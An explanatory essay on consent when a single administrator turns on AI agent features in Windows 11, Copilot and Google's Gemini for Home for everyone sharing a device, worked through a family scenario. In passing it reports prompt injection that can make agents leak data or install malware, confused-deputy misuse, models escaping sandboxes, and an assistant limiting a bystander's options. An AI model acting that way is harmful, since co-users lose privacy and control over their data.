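# Consent when one administrator turns on AI agents for everyone who uses a device

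## Accounts, administrators and agents

Computers and smart-home systems often have several users, but only one or two people control the settings. An administrator is a person whose account can change settings for the whole device or home. A standard user has an account on the same device but cannot change the settings that apply to everyone. Software makers have begun to add AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks themselves, and to let only administrators turn them on. In a test version of Windows 11, for example, only an administrator can turn on the agent features, which are then on for every account, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). This creates asymmetric consent, in which one person agrees and some of the effects fall on people who did not. Co-users, the people who use the device or home system but did not make that choice, may not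 know that anyone made it.

### What an administrator can do

An account is a computer's record of one person, with a name, usually a password, some preferences and a folder for that person's files. According to Apple's undated help page *Add a user or group on Mac*, everyone who uses a Mac should have their own account, so that each can change settings without affecting the others. The account that someone creates when first setting up a Mac is an administrator account. In a family, the administrator is therefore often whoever set up the computer, and the family may not have chosen that person for the role.

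Standard users on a Mac can install apps and change their own settings, but they cannot add users or change anyone else's settings. On Windows, installing a program is an administrative task, as is changing a setting that affects other users, according to Microsoft's *Local accounts* (also undated). When a standard user attempts either task, Windows can ask for an administrator's password, which the administrator can type in while the standard user stays signed in.

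Accounts also keep users' files separate. Every file and folder on a Windows computer has permissions, which are rules about who may open or change it, and by default these keep one standard user out of another's folder. An administrator can change the permissions and take control of the files at any time, so, encryption aside, permissions do little to keep a standard user's documents private from the administrator. Someone who administers a computer has therefore never needed an AI agent to read a partner's letters on it, and any judgement about agents has to start from what the administrator could already do.

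Smart-home systems use this arrangement under other names. In the Google Home app, an Admin can add and remove people, delete the home and manage every setting. An Admin can also view camera footage and the record of when people were at home, according to an undated Google help page. A Member can do much less. An Admin decides whether each Member can change home-wide settings or see the history by turning two permissions, Settings and Activity, on or off. Google suggests Admin access for "trusted partners" and for people who help to manage the home. The arrangement carries over imperfectly because a kitchen speaker has no sign-in screen, so anyone within earshot can talk to it, including visitors who have no account in the home.

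On an employer's device, the administrator is usually the IT department, which configures the machine remotely, and the employee typically works as a standard user. Grand Valley State University's *Windows 11* help page (undated) describes a strict version of this arrangement, in which people who need administrator rights on a university computer must request them and the system signs them out after at most 20 hours and 15 minutes. What the employer can see depends partly on who owns the device. According to Microsoft's *What information can my organization see when I enroll my device?* (undated), an organisation using Intune, Microsoft's device management service, cannot see browsing history, email, passwords or the content of documents. On a company-owned Windows computer, it can query file names, event logs and running programs. It can also locate a lost device if the company owns it.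 These limits apply only to Intune, and an employer that installs separate monitoring software may see much more.

### What an AI agent adds

Administrators already make choices for other users, such as installing printer drivers, virus scanners and system updates, and few people would say that every member of a family has to approve each one. The argument for treating agents differently is based on what agents do.

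The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026. It describes agents as systems that take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. By this test, an assistant that only searches the web and reports what it found is not an agent. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, similarly defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy.

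Ordinary software can do parts of this. A search index covers every document on a disk, and a backup program copies files at night with nobody present, but both follow steps that a programmer fixed in advance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its January 2026 report on agents that traditional software typically has one fixed way to solve a problem, whereas an agent might generate several and, given the right tools, carry one out. A person who asks an agent to sort out the car insurance leaves it to decide, as it works, which files to open and whom to write to.

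An agent tends to read widely because its task is open-ended. The executive summary of the ICO's *Tech futures* report warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly, that agents may process more personal information than a task needs, and that personal assistants may concentrate it in one place. These are a regulator's expectations about a young technology and don't show how often these problems occur.

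An agent also combines what it reads, which can reveal things that no single file contains. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, gives some examples. Someone could use a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries to work out when a home is empty. An agent that often reads messages aloud for its user could infer that the user sees poorly. Nobody has disclosed the sensitive fact in either case. These examples come from expert discussion, so they are good evidence that such inferences are possible but don't show how common they are.

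DRCF gives the example of an agent that shares confidential emails by mistake while managing an inbox. It also notes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost at the same moment, which leaves its user little chance to follow what it is doing.

Two known weaknesses of agents become more awkward when several people share a machine. In the first, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem, someone with narrow privileges induces a program with wider ones to use them on their behalf. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a user may persuade a broadly privileged agent to retrieve data that the user was never meant to see. On a family computer, that user might be a younger brother. The second weakness is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text hidden in a document or page and wrongly follows it as an instruction. Microsoft warned in the 2025 document that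 this could lead an agent to leak data or install malicious software. The leaked data could belong to someone other than the person who turned on agents.

### Four events that "enable" can mean

People who say that someone "enabled" agents on a computer may mean any of four events. Suppose Ana is the administrator of a family laptop and her brother Tom has a standard account on it.

- Ana makes agents possible. She turns on a device-wide setting, a switch that applies to every account once it is on. No agent has run yet. Microsoft describes its own Windows switch as having "no AI capabilities on its own" (December 2025).
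- Somebody starts an agent. A week later Tom opens an app and gives it a task, or Ana does so from her account.
- The agent reaches data. It opens documents, a calendar or a mailbox. The system may show a permission request at this point, a question that the user has to answer before the agent goes further.
- The agent acts on others. It declines an invitation in Tom's name, say, or cancels a booking that their mother made.

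Each event can involve different people. Only Ana decides whether to turn on the setting, but a permission request goes to whoever is at the keyboard. The data may concern someone else again, since Tom's documents could include letters from a friend who has never seen the laptop. A complaint that Ana has "let AI into Tom's files" is therefore premature on the day she turns the setting on. Dismissing the setting as only a switch is also a mistake, because nothing further could have happened without it.

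At the last stage, an assistant can harm others even when it works as intended and its user means no harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated small grid worlds in which an assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the same space. The assistant can raise its user's empowerment, roughly the range of things the user is able to bring about, by choosing actions that reduce the bystander's. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending strongly on the assistant's goal and abilities. A grid world is far simpler than a house, so the percentages are weak evidence about real homes. But an agent that books the only family car for Ana every weekend could limit the rest of the family in the same way. People can also use assistants maliciously. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review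 of earlier studies, includes a case in which an impersonator got an assistant to broadcast false claims about another person.

In a home system, making an assistant available can be almost the same as starting it. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, which is undated but mentions a 2026 speaker, the new assistant becomes available to everyone in the home as soon as the home switches to it, and compatible devices stop using the older Google Assistant. The next person who asks the kitchen speaker for a timer starts the new one, perhaps without knowing that the assistant has changed. Gemini for Home controls household devices and edits calendars on request, so it falls near the edge of DRCF's definition of an agent.

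### What makes consent valid

Consent is a person's permission for something that affects them. Jenkins and colleagues observe that privacy rules have typically treated it as a single event in which an individual allows one service to do something for a stated purpose. People usually expect valid consent to be informed, free, specific, revocable and given by the person concerned, though legal definitions word these conditions differently from place to place. All five conditions are harder to meet when an administrator turns on an agent for other people.

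People can give informed consent only if they know what they are agreeing to. Tom may hear from Ana that "the AI stuff is on now" and picture a chatbot that answers when he types to it. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes the same misunderstanding in group chats that included Liv, a personalised agent. Members who accepted "an AI in the chat" pictured an assistant whose memory belongs to the person talking to it, so they had agreed to Liv's presence but not to what she did with their data. Correcting this would mean explaining to each participant where the data goes, and according to the paper, nobody does so in practice.

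Consent is free only if refusing is a real option. If Tom needs the laptop for his coursework and it is the only one in the house, he must either accept the setting or go without a computer. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO has warned that explicit consent to an agent's use of specially protected data, such as health information, may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice. For example, the system could also work without that data.

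Specific consent covers only a particular purpose. Permission to tidy a downloads folder, for example, would not extend to reading the tax return inside it. A home-wide switch is far less specific. Google states that devices a household adds later, and existing devices that become compatible later, will also use Gemini for Home. The person who agreed could not have known which devices those would be.

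Consent is revocable if a person can withdraw it and the withdrawal has some effect. Google does not let a home return to the older assistant after the change, although Anish Kattukaran (2025), the company's product chief for the Home line, wrote that upgrading was optional "at this time". According to Google, someone who lives there can leave the home in the app but then loses access to its devices, while the speakers stay available to everyone else. That person still has to live around the speakers. Even where a system lets people withdraw consent, the withdrawal may come too late. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that shares a user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another, leaving the address with the first.

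A device-wide setting most plainly puts the last condition in doubt. Ana can agree to let an agent work with her own files and messages. It is much less clear that her agreement covers Tom's files and messages, and she has no obvious standing to agree for the friend whose letters he keeps. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who never dealt with the agent. One answer is per-user opt-in, which keeps the feature off for each person until that person turns it on, though it would do nothing for the friend.

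Evidence on how people handle such arrangements comes from three settings. In homes, relatives and housemates share computers and speakers, mostly on trust, and one person usually knows more than the rest about configuring the devices. In abusive relationships, a partner may use control of devices and accounts to watch, restrict or harass the other, which researchers call technology-facilitated abuse. At work, the employer chooses the software and also pays the wages, so an employee who refuses could lose income as well as the use of a laptop.

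## What changes for the others when one person turns agents on

Ana turned agents on for Tom with a Windows 11 setting called "Experimental agentic features". Microsoft offered it in late 2025 to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. The setting is off by default, but Microsoft explained in December 2025 that, once on, it covers even other administrators' accounts.

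Brink's tutorial on the independent site ElevenForum, *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, explains that an administrator turns the feature on by opening Settings, choosing System and then AI components, moving the switch, and clicking "Turn on" when Windows asks for confirmation. Brink also supplies a small file that does the same by changing one value in the registry, the database where Windows stores its configuration. That value applies to the whole machine, so a standard user has no separate switch to turn the feature off.

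### What the setting makes possible

Once the setting is on, Windows can create separate agent accounts. When Tom gives an agent a task, the agent works under its own account instead of his. This lets Windows give the agent fewer permissions than Tom has and record which actions were the agent's and which were his. Microsoft's October 2025 blog post *Securing AI agents on Windows* describes the agent account as a standard account, and compares sharing files with an agent to sharing them with a relative or coworker who uses the same computer.

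The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can click, type and scroll there while Tom does something else, and it sees little of what is on his screen.

An agent can get access to read and change files in six subfolders of the personal folder of the person it works for: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Many people keep nearly all their own documents in these subfolders, so the limit protects those documents less than it might seem to. It gives more protection to the rest of the personal folder, where a web browser, for example, normally stores its data.

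Agents can also use much of what a computer's users share. By default, this includes every app installed for all users, although Microsoft notes that people can install an app for particular users instead. It also includes any folder open to all signed-in accounts, such as the Windows Public folder.

### How Windows came to ask each person

In the first version, an agent did not need to ask before opening a person's main folders. Microsoft wrote in October 2025 that during the preview Copilot Actions, the first agent to use the feature, would have access to folders such as Documents and Pictures. It would need authorisation only for anything beyond those folders and what was already open to all accounts. In the same post, Microsoft stated the principle that an agent gets access only to what a person has explicitly allowed, such as local files. These statements are consistent only if turning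 on the setting counts as explicit permission. That reading is defensible on a computer with one user, but on a shared computer it would mean that the administrator had given explicit permission for somebody else's Documents folder.

Microsoft's October post says that Copilot Actions stays off until "the user" turns on the setting, and *Ignite 2025* (2025), a post from the company's November conference, uses the same phrase. Only the support page explains that this user must be an administrator. A standard user who read just the blog posts could reasonably have expected to make the choice themselves.

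The November post also promises a stricter rule. Under the standard security policy, Windows would ask for consent the first time an agent tried to access sensitive information such as files or apps. A matching control appeared on the support page only later. In the version of Microsoft's instructions that Brink reproduces, the only way given to keep agents out of the six folders is to turn the whole setting off, which only an administrator can do. A standard user who wanted an agent's help with a web page but did not want it in Documents would have had to ask the administrator to turn the feature off for everyone.

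Microsoft removed this difficulty in an update dated 5 December 2025. From test build 26100.7344 onwards, each agent has its own page in Settings, with three options for the six folders:

- "Allow Always" lets the agent into the folders whenever it needs them.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows show a permission request whenever the agent needs them.
- "Never allow" makes Windows turn the agent down.

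If nobody has chosen an option, Windows prompts the user to choose one. Microsoft describes the options as covering the six folders together, so someone who wants an agent to tidy Downloads must also let it into Documents. The page does not explicitly say that each account keeps its own answers, though this is a fair inference because the folders belong to the profile of whoever is signed in. This matters to co-users because, if one person's "Allow Always" applied to every account, the prompt would protect only the first person to answer it.

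The same update also made Windows request permission before an agent can run an agent connector, a link that lets the agent use an app or a Windows tool directly. Microsoft had announced two built-in connectors in November, one for finding and organising files and one for changing Windows settings such as dark mode.

### A family with one computer

Suppose Maria is the administrator of a family PC, and her partner Daniel and their fifteen-year-old daughter Leah have standard accounts on it. The PC runs build 26100.7344 or later, and the setting works as Microsoft described it in December 2025.

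On Monday, Maria turns on the setting and clicks through the confirmation, which also turns it on for Daniel and Leah. Microsoft describes the confirmation box Maria sees but doesn't describe any notice to the other two, so they probably learn of the change only if Maria tells them or they come across an agent in an app. No agent has opened anything of theirs yet.

On Tuesday, Maria asks Copilot Actions to sort her receipts. Windows asks whether the agent may use her folders, and she agrees. Her consent does not give the agent access to Daniel's Documents folder. The six folders belong to the person the agent works for, and Microsoft's principles say that an agent must not have more permissions, including administrative rights, than the person who started it. The agent also runs under a standard account, and ordinary Windows file permissions keep one standard account out of another's folders.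 These three facts support the conclusion that Daniel's folder stays off limits, but it is an inference about what happens in practice.

As an administrator, Maria could copy Daniel's files into her own Documents folder and ask the agent to summarise them, or share his folder directly with the agent account. The boundary around the agent prevents accidents and limits what a hijacked agent could reach, but it does little against an administrator who intends to get past it. The agent adds speed, since it could read in a few minutes what would take Maria an evening.

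Leah asks the agent to collect pictures for a school project. She answers the permission request herself. Microsoft describes no separate rule for teenagers and no request to a parent, though an app may have its own age limits. If Daniel has left scanned tax papers in the Public folder, Leah's agent can open them, as Leah already could. The three options in Settings cover only the six personal folders, so nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that Windows would ask Daniel, or even Leah, first.

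| Person | What changes | What this person can refuse | What this person cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, parent and administrator | She can start agents that use the workspace, and so can everyone else | Any agent's access to her six folders, and the setting as a whole | Exempt Daniel or Leah while leaving the setting on (inference) |
| Daniel, second adult, standard user | He can start agents, although he did not choose the setting. Other people's agents can reach what he keeps in folders open to all accounts | Starting an agent, and an agent's access to his six folders (inference that his answer is his own) | Turn the setting off, or keep others' agents out of a shared folder while leaving his files there (inference) |
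| Leah, teenager, standard user | The same as for Daniel | The same as for Daniel | Turn the setting off, or keep using these agents if Maria turns it off |

Daniel's one practical defence is to move the tax papers into his own Documents folder, but he would first have to know that agents were on. He might find out by accident. In the late 2025 preview, an active Copilot Actions conversation could stop the computer from going to sleep and could trigger a warning at shutdown that "someone else" was still using the PC. Microsoft listed both as known issues. If Daniel saw the warning, the "someone else" might be Maria's agent.

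Only an administrator can turn the setting off again. Turning it off would stop agents from using the workspace in all three accounts, including Leah's, even if she had come to rely on them for homework. It would not put back a file that an agent had moved or recall an email that it had sent. Both points are inferences from how such a setting works, since Microsoft describes turning it off as a way to limit access to the folders, not to reverse an agent's work.

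The setting therefore gives Daniel and Leah a new ability, which they can leave unused, and a modest new exposure through shared folders. Maria gains no new right to their private files. The case against the setting rests more on who can turn it off, and on nobody having to tell Daniel about it, than on what happens on Monday.

### Microsoft's principles and the feature it described

The same support page lists Microsoft's goals and principles for agents in Windows, some of which would resolve Daniel's concerns if the product fully met them. They are commitments about the direction of the design, and Microsoft said it would add finer controls before general release. Comparing them with the preview still shows which parts of the problem the company had dealt with by December 2025.

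One goal is that users approve all requests for their data and all actions that an agent takes. The December version comes fairly close for the six folders, because Windows prompts the user by default. But "Allow Always" lets a person approve all later requests at once, with no end date, although another principle calls for permissions that are specific and "time bound". Microsoft describes no request for folders open to all accounts. The October post says only that Copilot Actions "may" ask for further approval before sensitive steps. In every case, the person using the agent gives the approval, so if Leah's Pictures folder contains a photo of Daniel's medical letter, Leah decides whether her agent can access it.

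Another principle is that administrators and the system itself should not have special access to an agent, and that only the owner for whom it acts should. In the family's case, Maria should have no special access to an agent that Daniel has started, though she has such access to almost everything else on the machine. Microsoft's page does not explain how Windows would do this. In its November post from the same period, the company offered IT administrators event logs that record when agents use connectors in the workspace. A defender of the principle could answer that reading a log is different from controlling an agent, but the difference may be small for Daniel, because a log of what his agent did could reveal what he had been working on.

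Under the principle, Maria may have no special access to Daniel's agent, but she alone still decides whether he can have one. Microsoft has treated access and availability as separate questions. One reason to do so is that agents bring security risks, such as prompt injection, to the whole machine, and whoever looks after the machine has some claim to decide whether to accept those risks. This is a stronger reason to let Maria keep agents off than to let her turn them on for everyone.

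### What changed in 2026

The preview setting may no longer work as it did. Microsoft's support page still included the sentence about all users when it was last edited, in December 2025. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), a long post from June about how Windows confines agents, does not mention the switch. This is weak evidence that the company had moved on, and it does not show that the switch has gone. The claim that one administrator turns these features on for every account is therefore well supported only for the preview as of December 2025. To find out whether it still holds in December 2026, someone would have to check Settings on a Windows 11 computer.

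The June post introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which runs an agent, or code that it writes, inside a boundary that Windows enforces. MXC became generally available in October 2026. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), Microsoft's announcement, developers and IT administrators define which files and network addresses an agent can use, and the agent cannot widen the boundary itself. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent updating a website can change the site's files and read the live server's settings, but it cannot alter those settings, even if its model selects that as the quickest way to finish the job.

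MXC offers boundaries of different strengths. Process isolation runs the agent's code in the person's own session but restricts which files and sites it can reach. Session isolation, like the 2025 workspace, runs the agent in a separate session under a separate account, away from the person's screen, clipboard and keyboard. Microsoft also planned a stronger boundary that uses the computer's hardware, citing language models' growing ability to escape from sandboxes. A boundary around Maria's agent protects Daniel's files only as long as the agent cannot break out.

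MXC could reduce how much each agent reaches, but it does not give Daniel a say. A company's IT department can help set the boundaries for its staff, and *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that policies for managing these boundaries centrally were due "soon". A household has no IT department, so in most homes the agent's developer would presumably set them, subject to whatever choices the app offers the person who runs it. A well-drawn boundary might keep Maria's agent from ever looking in the Public folder, but Daniel would have no way of knowing whether it did.

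The June post also shows that agents can run on Windows in other ways. Microsoft names OpenClaw, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code as agents that people run locally, and presents containment as a way to avoid giving an agent "the full authority of the user's session". An agent that runs without containment could therefore have the same access as the person who started it. A standard user who can install such an agent may not need Maria's switch at all, although this is an inference. If so, leaving the setting off would not keep agents off the family PC, and Maria could not rely on it to control what Leah installs.

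Microsoft's newer Copilot app divides the decision differently. It includes Cowork, an agent that drafts and sends email, schedules meetings and manages files. By default, Cowork asks permission before certain actions, including writing files, according to Brink's October tutorial, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026). A person can turn on a setting that lets Cowork take some steps without asking, such as opening tabs, taking screenshots and using web pages. The tutorial explains how to change this setting for one account or for all users.

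Microsoft's *Configure Microsoft Copilot policies* (2026), a help page from August, explains what happens when an administrator sets the policy behind this choice. It has three states:

- If nobody configures it, users can turn the setting on or off for themselves.
- If the administrator enables it, Cowork can take actions on each user's behalf, and users cannot change this.
- If the administrator disables it, Cowork cannot take such actions, and again users cannot change this.

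If the administrator leaves the Cowork policy unset, Daniel and Leah have more control than they had under the 2025 switch, because each of them makes the choice. Enabling it gives them less control than the switch did, because they can no longer turn automatic actions off. The 2025 switch made agents possible but, from December, let each person answer "Never allow". Microsoft doesn't let the administrator suggest a default that users can override.

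Even with the policy enabled, Cowork acts only when someone gives it a task. Brink's tutorial also lists actions for which Copilot always asks or hands control back, whatever the setting, including making payments, sending messages to other people, deleting files, and giving personal information to websites. An administrator who enabled the policy would remove some of Daniel's permission requests but leave those with the most serious consequences. Microsoft wrote the help page for organisations, and people are most likely to meet a locked setting at work. According to Microsoft's reference list of Windows AI policies, a different policy, for the 2025 agent workspace, applies to devices and cannot be applied to individual users.

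In October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* that Copilot will be able to use information from the PC and act on it, with "your permission". Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* that features drawing on local data were due in the coming months. On a shared computer, "your permission" could mean Maria's or Daniel's. The phrase "the user" was ambiguous in the same way in 2025, and it turned out to mean the administrator.

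### One opt-in for a whole home

Maria's family also has smart speakers, and here one person's decision reaches further because the switch to Gemini for Home applies to the whole household at once. *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, an undated Google help page, describes the opt-in. The Google Home app shows a notification that reads "Introducing Gemini for Home", and the person who taps it follows prompts that include choosing a voice and a content filter and acknowledging some disclosures. That person can also choose "Not now". If the home has a paid Google Home Premium subscription, the app then offers the upgrade again when someone opens it and leaves a message in its inbox.

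Google's help pages address the recipient of the invitation as "you" and don't say which household members can receive it. Users reach the upgrade through Home settings, so it seems likely that Maria could opt in as an Admin and that Daniel could do so only as a Member with the Settings permission. This is an inference from how the app divides its controls, and Google may apply a narrower rule.

The help pages also don't mention any message to the rest of the household after the change. Daniel might notice that the speaker has a new voice, because the choice of voice applies to everyone. To be sure, he could ask the speaker what it is. Google says Gemini should answer that it is a language model. He could also look at the list of voices in the app, where colour names indicate the old Google Assistant and plant names indicate Gemini. Google offers these checks to people who are unsure whether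 their own upgrade worked, but they would work just as well for someone who had no part in the decision.

On the Windows PC, Maria can turn the setting off and return everyone to where they were, apart from anything an agent has already done. Google doesn't let her reverse the switch on the speakers. This makes it more important for Daniel to talk to her before she switches them, because afterwards he could at most persuade her to adjust the settings.

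Some of these settings affect other people in the house. The assistant always filters sensitive topics for children whose voices it recognises, and by default it does so for guests too. Whoever manages the home can extend the filter to everyone or turn it off for everyone except those children. Another setting, Continued Conversation, keeps a speaker listening for a few seconds after it answers, so that people can reply without saying "Hey Google" again. A visitor used to speakers that respond only to those words would not expect this.

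Cameras bring the greatest change. Households that pay for the most expensive plan and have suitable Nest cameras can search their video history by voice, for example by asking the speaker "What happened in my home today?" and hearing a summary. Household managers can limit this to people whose voices the system recognises, or open it to others, including guests and children. The same plan offers Home Brief, a daily summary of what the cameras recorded. The cameras may have been recording Leah's return from school for years, and an Admin could already have looked through the footage. With Gemini, a family friend might be able to ask the kitchen speaker when she came home, if Maria had allowed guests to search. Google's pages do not mention asking people in Leah's position for their consent.

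This is a paid extra that someone has to set up, so opting in to Gemini for Home does not by itself expose anyone's movements. The feature still shows how a home differs from a shared PC. Daniel has his own account on the PC, and Windows can prompt him there before an agent opens his folders. A hallway camera films him no matter who is signed in, and one person's settings determine who can ask about the footage.

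Amazon's enrolment terms, not Google's rules, determine whether one member of a household can switch everyone to its assistant, Alexa+, and whether the household can switch back.

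## Three views of who should decide

Maria decided for Daniel and Leah on the family PC, and she can do so again on the speakers. People disagree about whether an administrator is entitled to make such decisions. Their positions fall into three broad views:

- Administrator's choice: the administrator may decide for the device, as long as the system asks each user when an agent wants that user's data.
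- Individual agreement: each person must agree before agents can affect them.
- Protective limits: agreement cannot protect people who depend on the administrator. Limits on the administrator's power, rules that a wider group has agreed and a safe way to leave have to protect them instead.

Scholars have published arguments for much of the individual agreement and protective limits views. A published defence of administrator's choice for AI agents is hard to find, so that view has to be inferred from how companies design their products.

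### Administrator's choice

The clearest example is the Windows preview of late 2025, in which only an administrator could turn agents on, and Windows asked each user for permission before an agent opened that user's main folders. Microsoft explained at length why agents get separate accounts and workspaces. It did not explain why one person should decide for everyone, and its October 2025 post mentions relatives and coworkers only as people a user might share files with. A defender of this arrangement has to build the case from the design and from older writing on security and ownership.

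The best reason to let the administrator decide is that someone must be responsible for security. Microsoft recommends that people understand the security implications of an agent before enabling one. On a family PC, someone has to follow that advice and clean up if an agent installs malicious software, and Maria already does this work. If Daniel and Leah could each turn agents on for the whole machine, either could create a risk that she would have to deal with.

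This reason is stronger at work. A company has duties over its customers' records, and it would struggle to meet them if every employee set the rules for agents. In June 2026 Microsoft described tools that let organisations limit what agents do and let IT teams observe the agents they deploy.

The administrator's-choice view also leaves the user something to decide. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (February 2026) announced an effort called User Transparency and Consent as part of the company's security programme. A defender of this view can therefore say that Maria judges the risk to the machine and Daniel decides what an agent may do with his files.

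Another reason comes from Microsoft's remark that the switch has no AI capabilities of its own. The company calls it "a security feature for agents like Copilot Actions", because turning it on creates the separate account and workspace that confine an agent. This is a good argument on a PC where people would run agents anyway. If Leah already has an agent running with full access to her session, a confined one would be an improvement. The argument is much weaker on a PC with no agents, because Copilot Actions stays off until someone turns on the setting, so the switch introduces the risk it contains.

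A defender might also appeal to ownership. The closest published statement of that position is in *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Doctorow, 2012), a talk at Google in which the author and campaigner Cory Doctorow describes and rejects what he calls "property maximalism". On this view, the owner of a computer has an absolute right to dictate the terms on which others use it, and anyone who dislikes the terms can find another computer.

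Ownership is a hard test to apply to a family PC, because Windows records who is an administrator but not who owns the computer. Daniel may have paid for the computer that Maria set up. A teenager who configured her parents' laptop may be its administrator without owning it. Doctorow also thinks that users have some claim to set policy on computers they do not own, which would apply even when the owner and the administrator are the same person.

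Doctorow starts from the reason for letting owners control their computers. Programmers cannot foresee every situation, so the person on the spot needs to be able to overrule the program. He argues that this also applies to users who don't own the computer. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that good decisions need knowledge found close to the problem, and on Karl Marx, who thought that workers had a legitimate claim over their workplace. He also notes that employees brought early PCs and spreadsheet programs into the office against the wishes of IT departments, sometimes risking their jobs, and that their firms profited enormously.

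This is a good argument for giving users more freedom, but it supports Leah more than Daniel. It would count against Maria if she turned agents off while Leah was using them for homework. Daniel wants no agents near his papers, and the argument offers him only the general idea that the person affected often knows best. Maria could also reply that knowing one's own work does not help much in judging whether a hijacked agent could leak the family's bank details. Doctorow says he knows of no easy answer to conflicts between owners and users.

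### "The administrator could do it anyway"

People who defend an administrator's decision often add that it changes nothing, because the administrator could already have installed far more intrusive software. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An administrator can already install software that reads every file on the device and records every keystroke.
2. A rule that keeps agents off until everyone agrees cannot stop an administrator from doing this.
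3. Therefore the rule does not protect other users from the administrator.
4. Therefore an administrator who turns agents on without asking does the other users no wrong.

The first two steps have strong support. The sixth law in Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security* is that "a computer is only as secure as the administrator is trustworthy". An untrustworthy administrator can change permissions, install malicious software and then hide the evidence. Microsoft wrote the list in 2000 (Microsoft, *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*) and later softened some of the other laws but kept this one word for word (Microsoft, *The immutable laws of security*).

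Browser makers reason in a similar way. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, does not treat an attack by someone who controls the device as a flaw in the browser. Its *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that anyone who can log in as another person, or run software with that person's privileges, can read the person's data and alter the programs meant to protect it. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* likewise lists local attacks among the reports that earn researchers no reward.

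Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because being able to do something does not entitle an administrator to do it. A landlord with a key to every flat can enter all of them, but the key gives no right to read the tenants' letters. The browser developers' position does not justify step 4 either, because it concerns which attacks a browser can prevent, and an attack that no browser can prevent may still be a serious wrong.

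Microsoft's own commentary on the sixth law, however, treats the administrator's unequalled power as a reason for more accountability. It recommends that employers check references, consider background checks, require two people for software installations and keep audit records on a system with a different administrator. Maria went through none of these checks, since she became the administrator by setting up the PC. Most of them would be absurd in a family, but the two-person rule would be quite easy to adapt. Windows could ask Daniel to confirm a device-wide setting before it took effect.

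Step 3 is also too strong, since a rule can protect people without being unbreakable. Chromium still advises people who share a computer to use separate accounts, although accounts don't protect against everyone. How much protection they give depends largely on the skill and effort needed to get past them. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) explains that invasions of privacy between people who are close need little technical skill and often use ordinary device and account settings. It cites a survey in which 31 per cent of participants admitted to looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. Few of those people would probably have installed hidden monitoring software.

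Effort deters people less at home than elsewhere. Schneier recalls that as a child he opened a four-digit padlock in his house by trying the combinations, of which there were 10,000. The lock might have stopped a burglar, but it could not stop a child with unlimited access and a free day. A small obstacle is therefore likely to stop a curious relative but unlikely to stop a determined one.

How much effort a switch saves depends on the product. The Windows setting saves Maria only the work of reading Daniel's documents, because she would still have to give them to the agent herself. Video search in a smart home saves far more, since an Admin who would never have watched a week of hallway footage can ask a speaker one question about it. Turning on a switch that the manufacturer provides also looks like routine maintenance, whereas someone who installs spyware has to admit, at least privately,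 that they are spying.

### Individual agreement

Supporters of individual agreement point out that a system can reach information people have not agreed to let it use. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an open-source agent that runs on a person's own machine, keeps a memory on disk and connects to services such as Slack, WhatsApp and email. In one example, an employee connects OpenClaw to a shared team workspace and asks it to summarise discussions, pick out tasks and draft follow-up messages. The employee has permission to read everything there, so the agent breaks no access rule, but the rest of the team may not know that an AI system is combining their comments, scheduling patterns and working relationships.

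Jin and colleagues describe this as a gap between configuration boundaries, which cover everything the settings let an agent reach, and consent boundaries, which cover only what the people concerned have agreed to. When one employee connects a channel, the configuration boundary expands to include everyone who writes in it, but the consent boundary does not change.

On this view, people in shared settings exchange information by default, with particular readers in mind. An agent reads that information, but it also stores it, combines it with other information and can reuse it later. Permission to read therefore does not settle whether the later uses are legitimate, even if each is technically authorised.

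A second example shows that this can cause harm even when nobody behaves badly. A student in a lab asks a shared agent to remember a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. Later another student asks the agent who is free on Friday. If the agent keeps one memory for the whole lab, the appointment can influence its answer. According to the OpenClaw documentation that Jin and colleagues cite, direct messages may share a main session unless someone configures stronger isolation. For people who do not fully trust one another, they recommend separate installations, or at least separate operating-system accounts, machines or containers.

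By that standard, the Windows preview does fairly well on the six personal folders. The two boundaries don't match in the Public folder or online. If Maria and Daniel share a calendar and Maria connects it to her agent, the agent can read Daniel's appointments too, but only Maria has agreed.

Jin and colleagues drew their scenarios from the software's design and documentation, so the scenarios show how the problem can arise but not how often it does. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* adds a real case. A mother posted a photo of her baby in a group chat that included the agent Liv, and was hurt when Liv did not react. Borges and Gill point out that the photo was now in a memory store belonging to one member of the group, which nobody had explained to her. Their evidence also doesn't show how common the problem is, because it comes from two months of use of an agent that Borges built himself and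 twelve interviews with people who met it.

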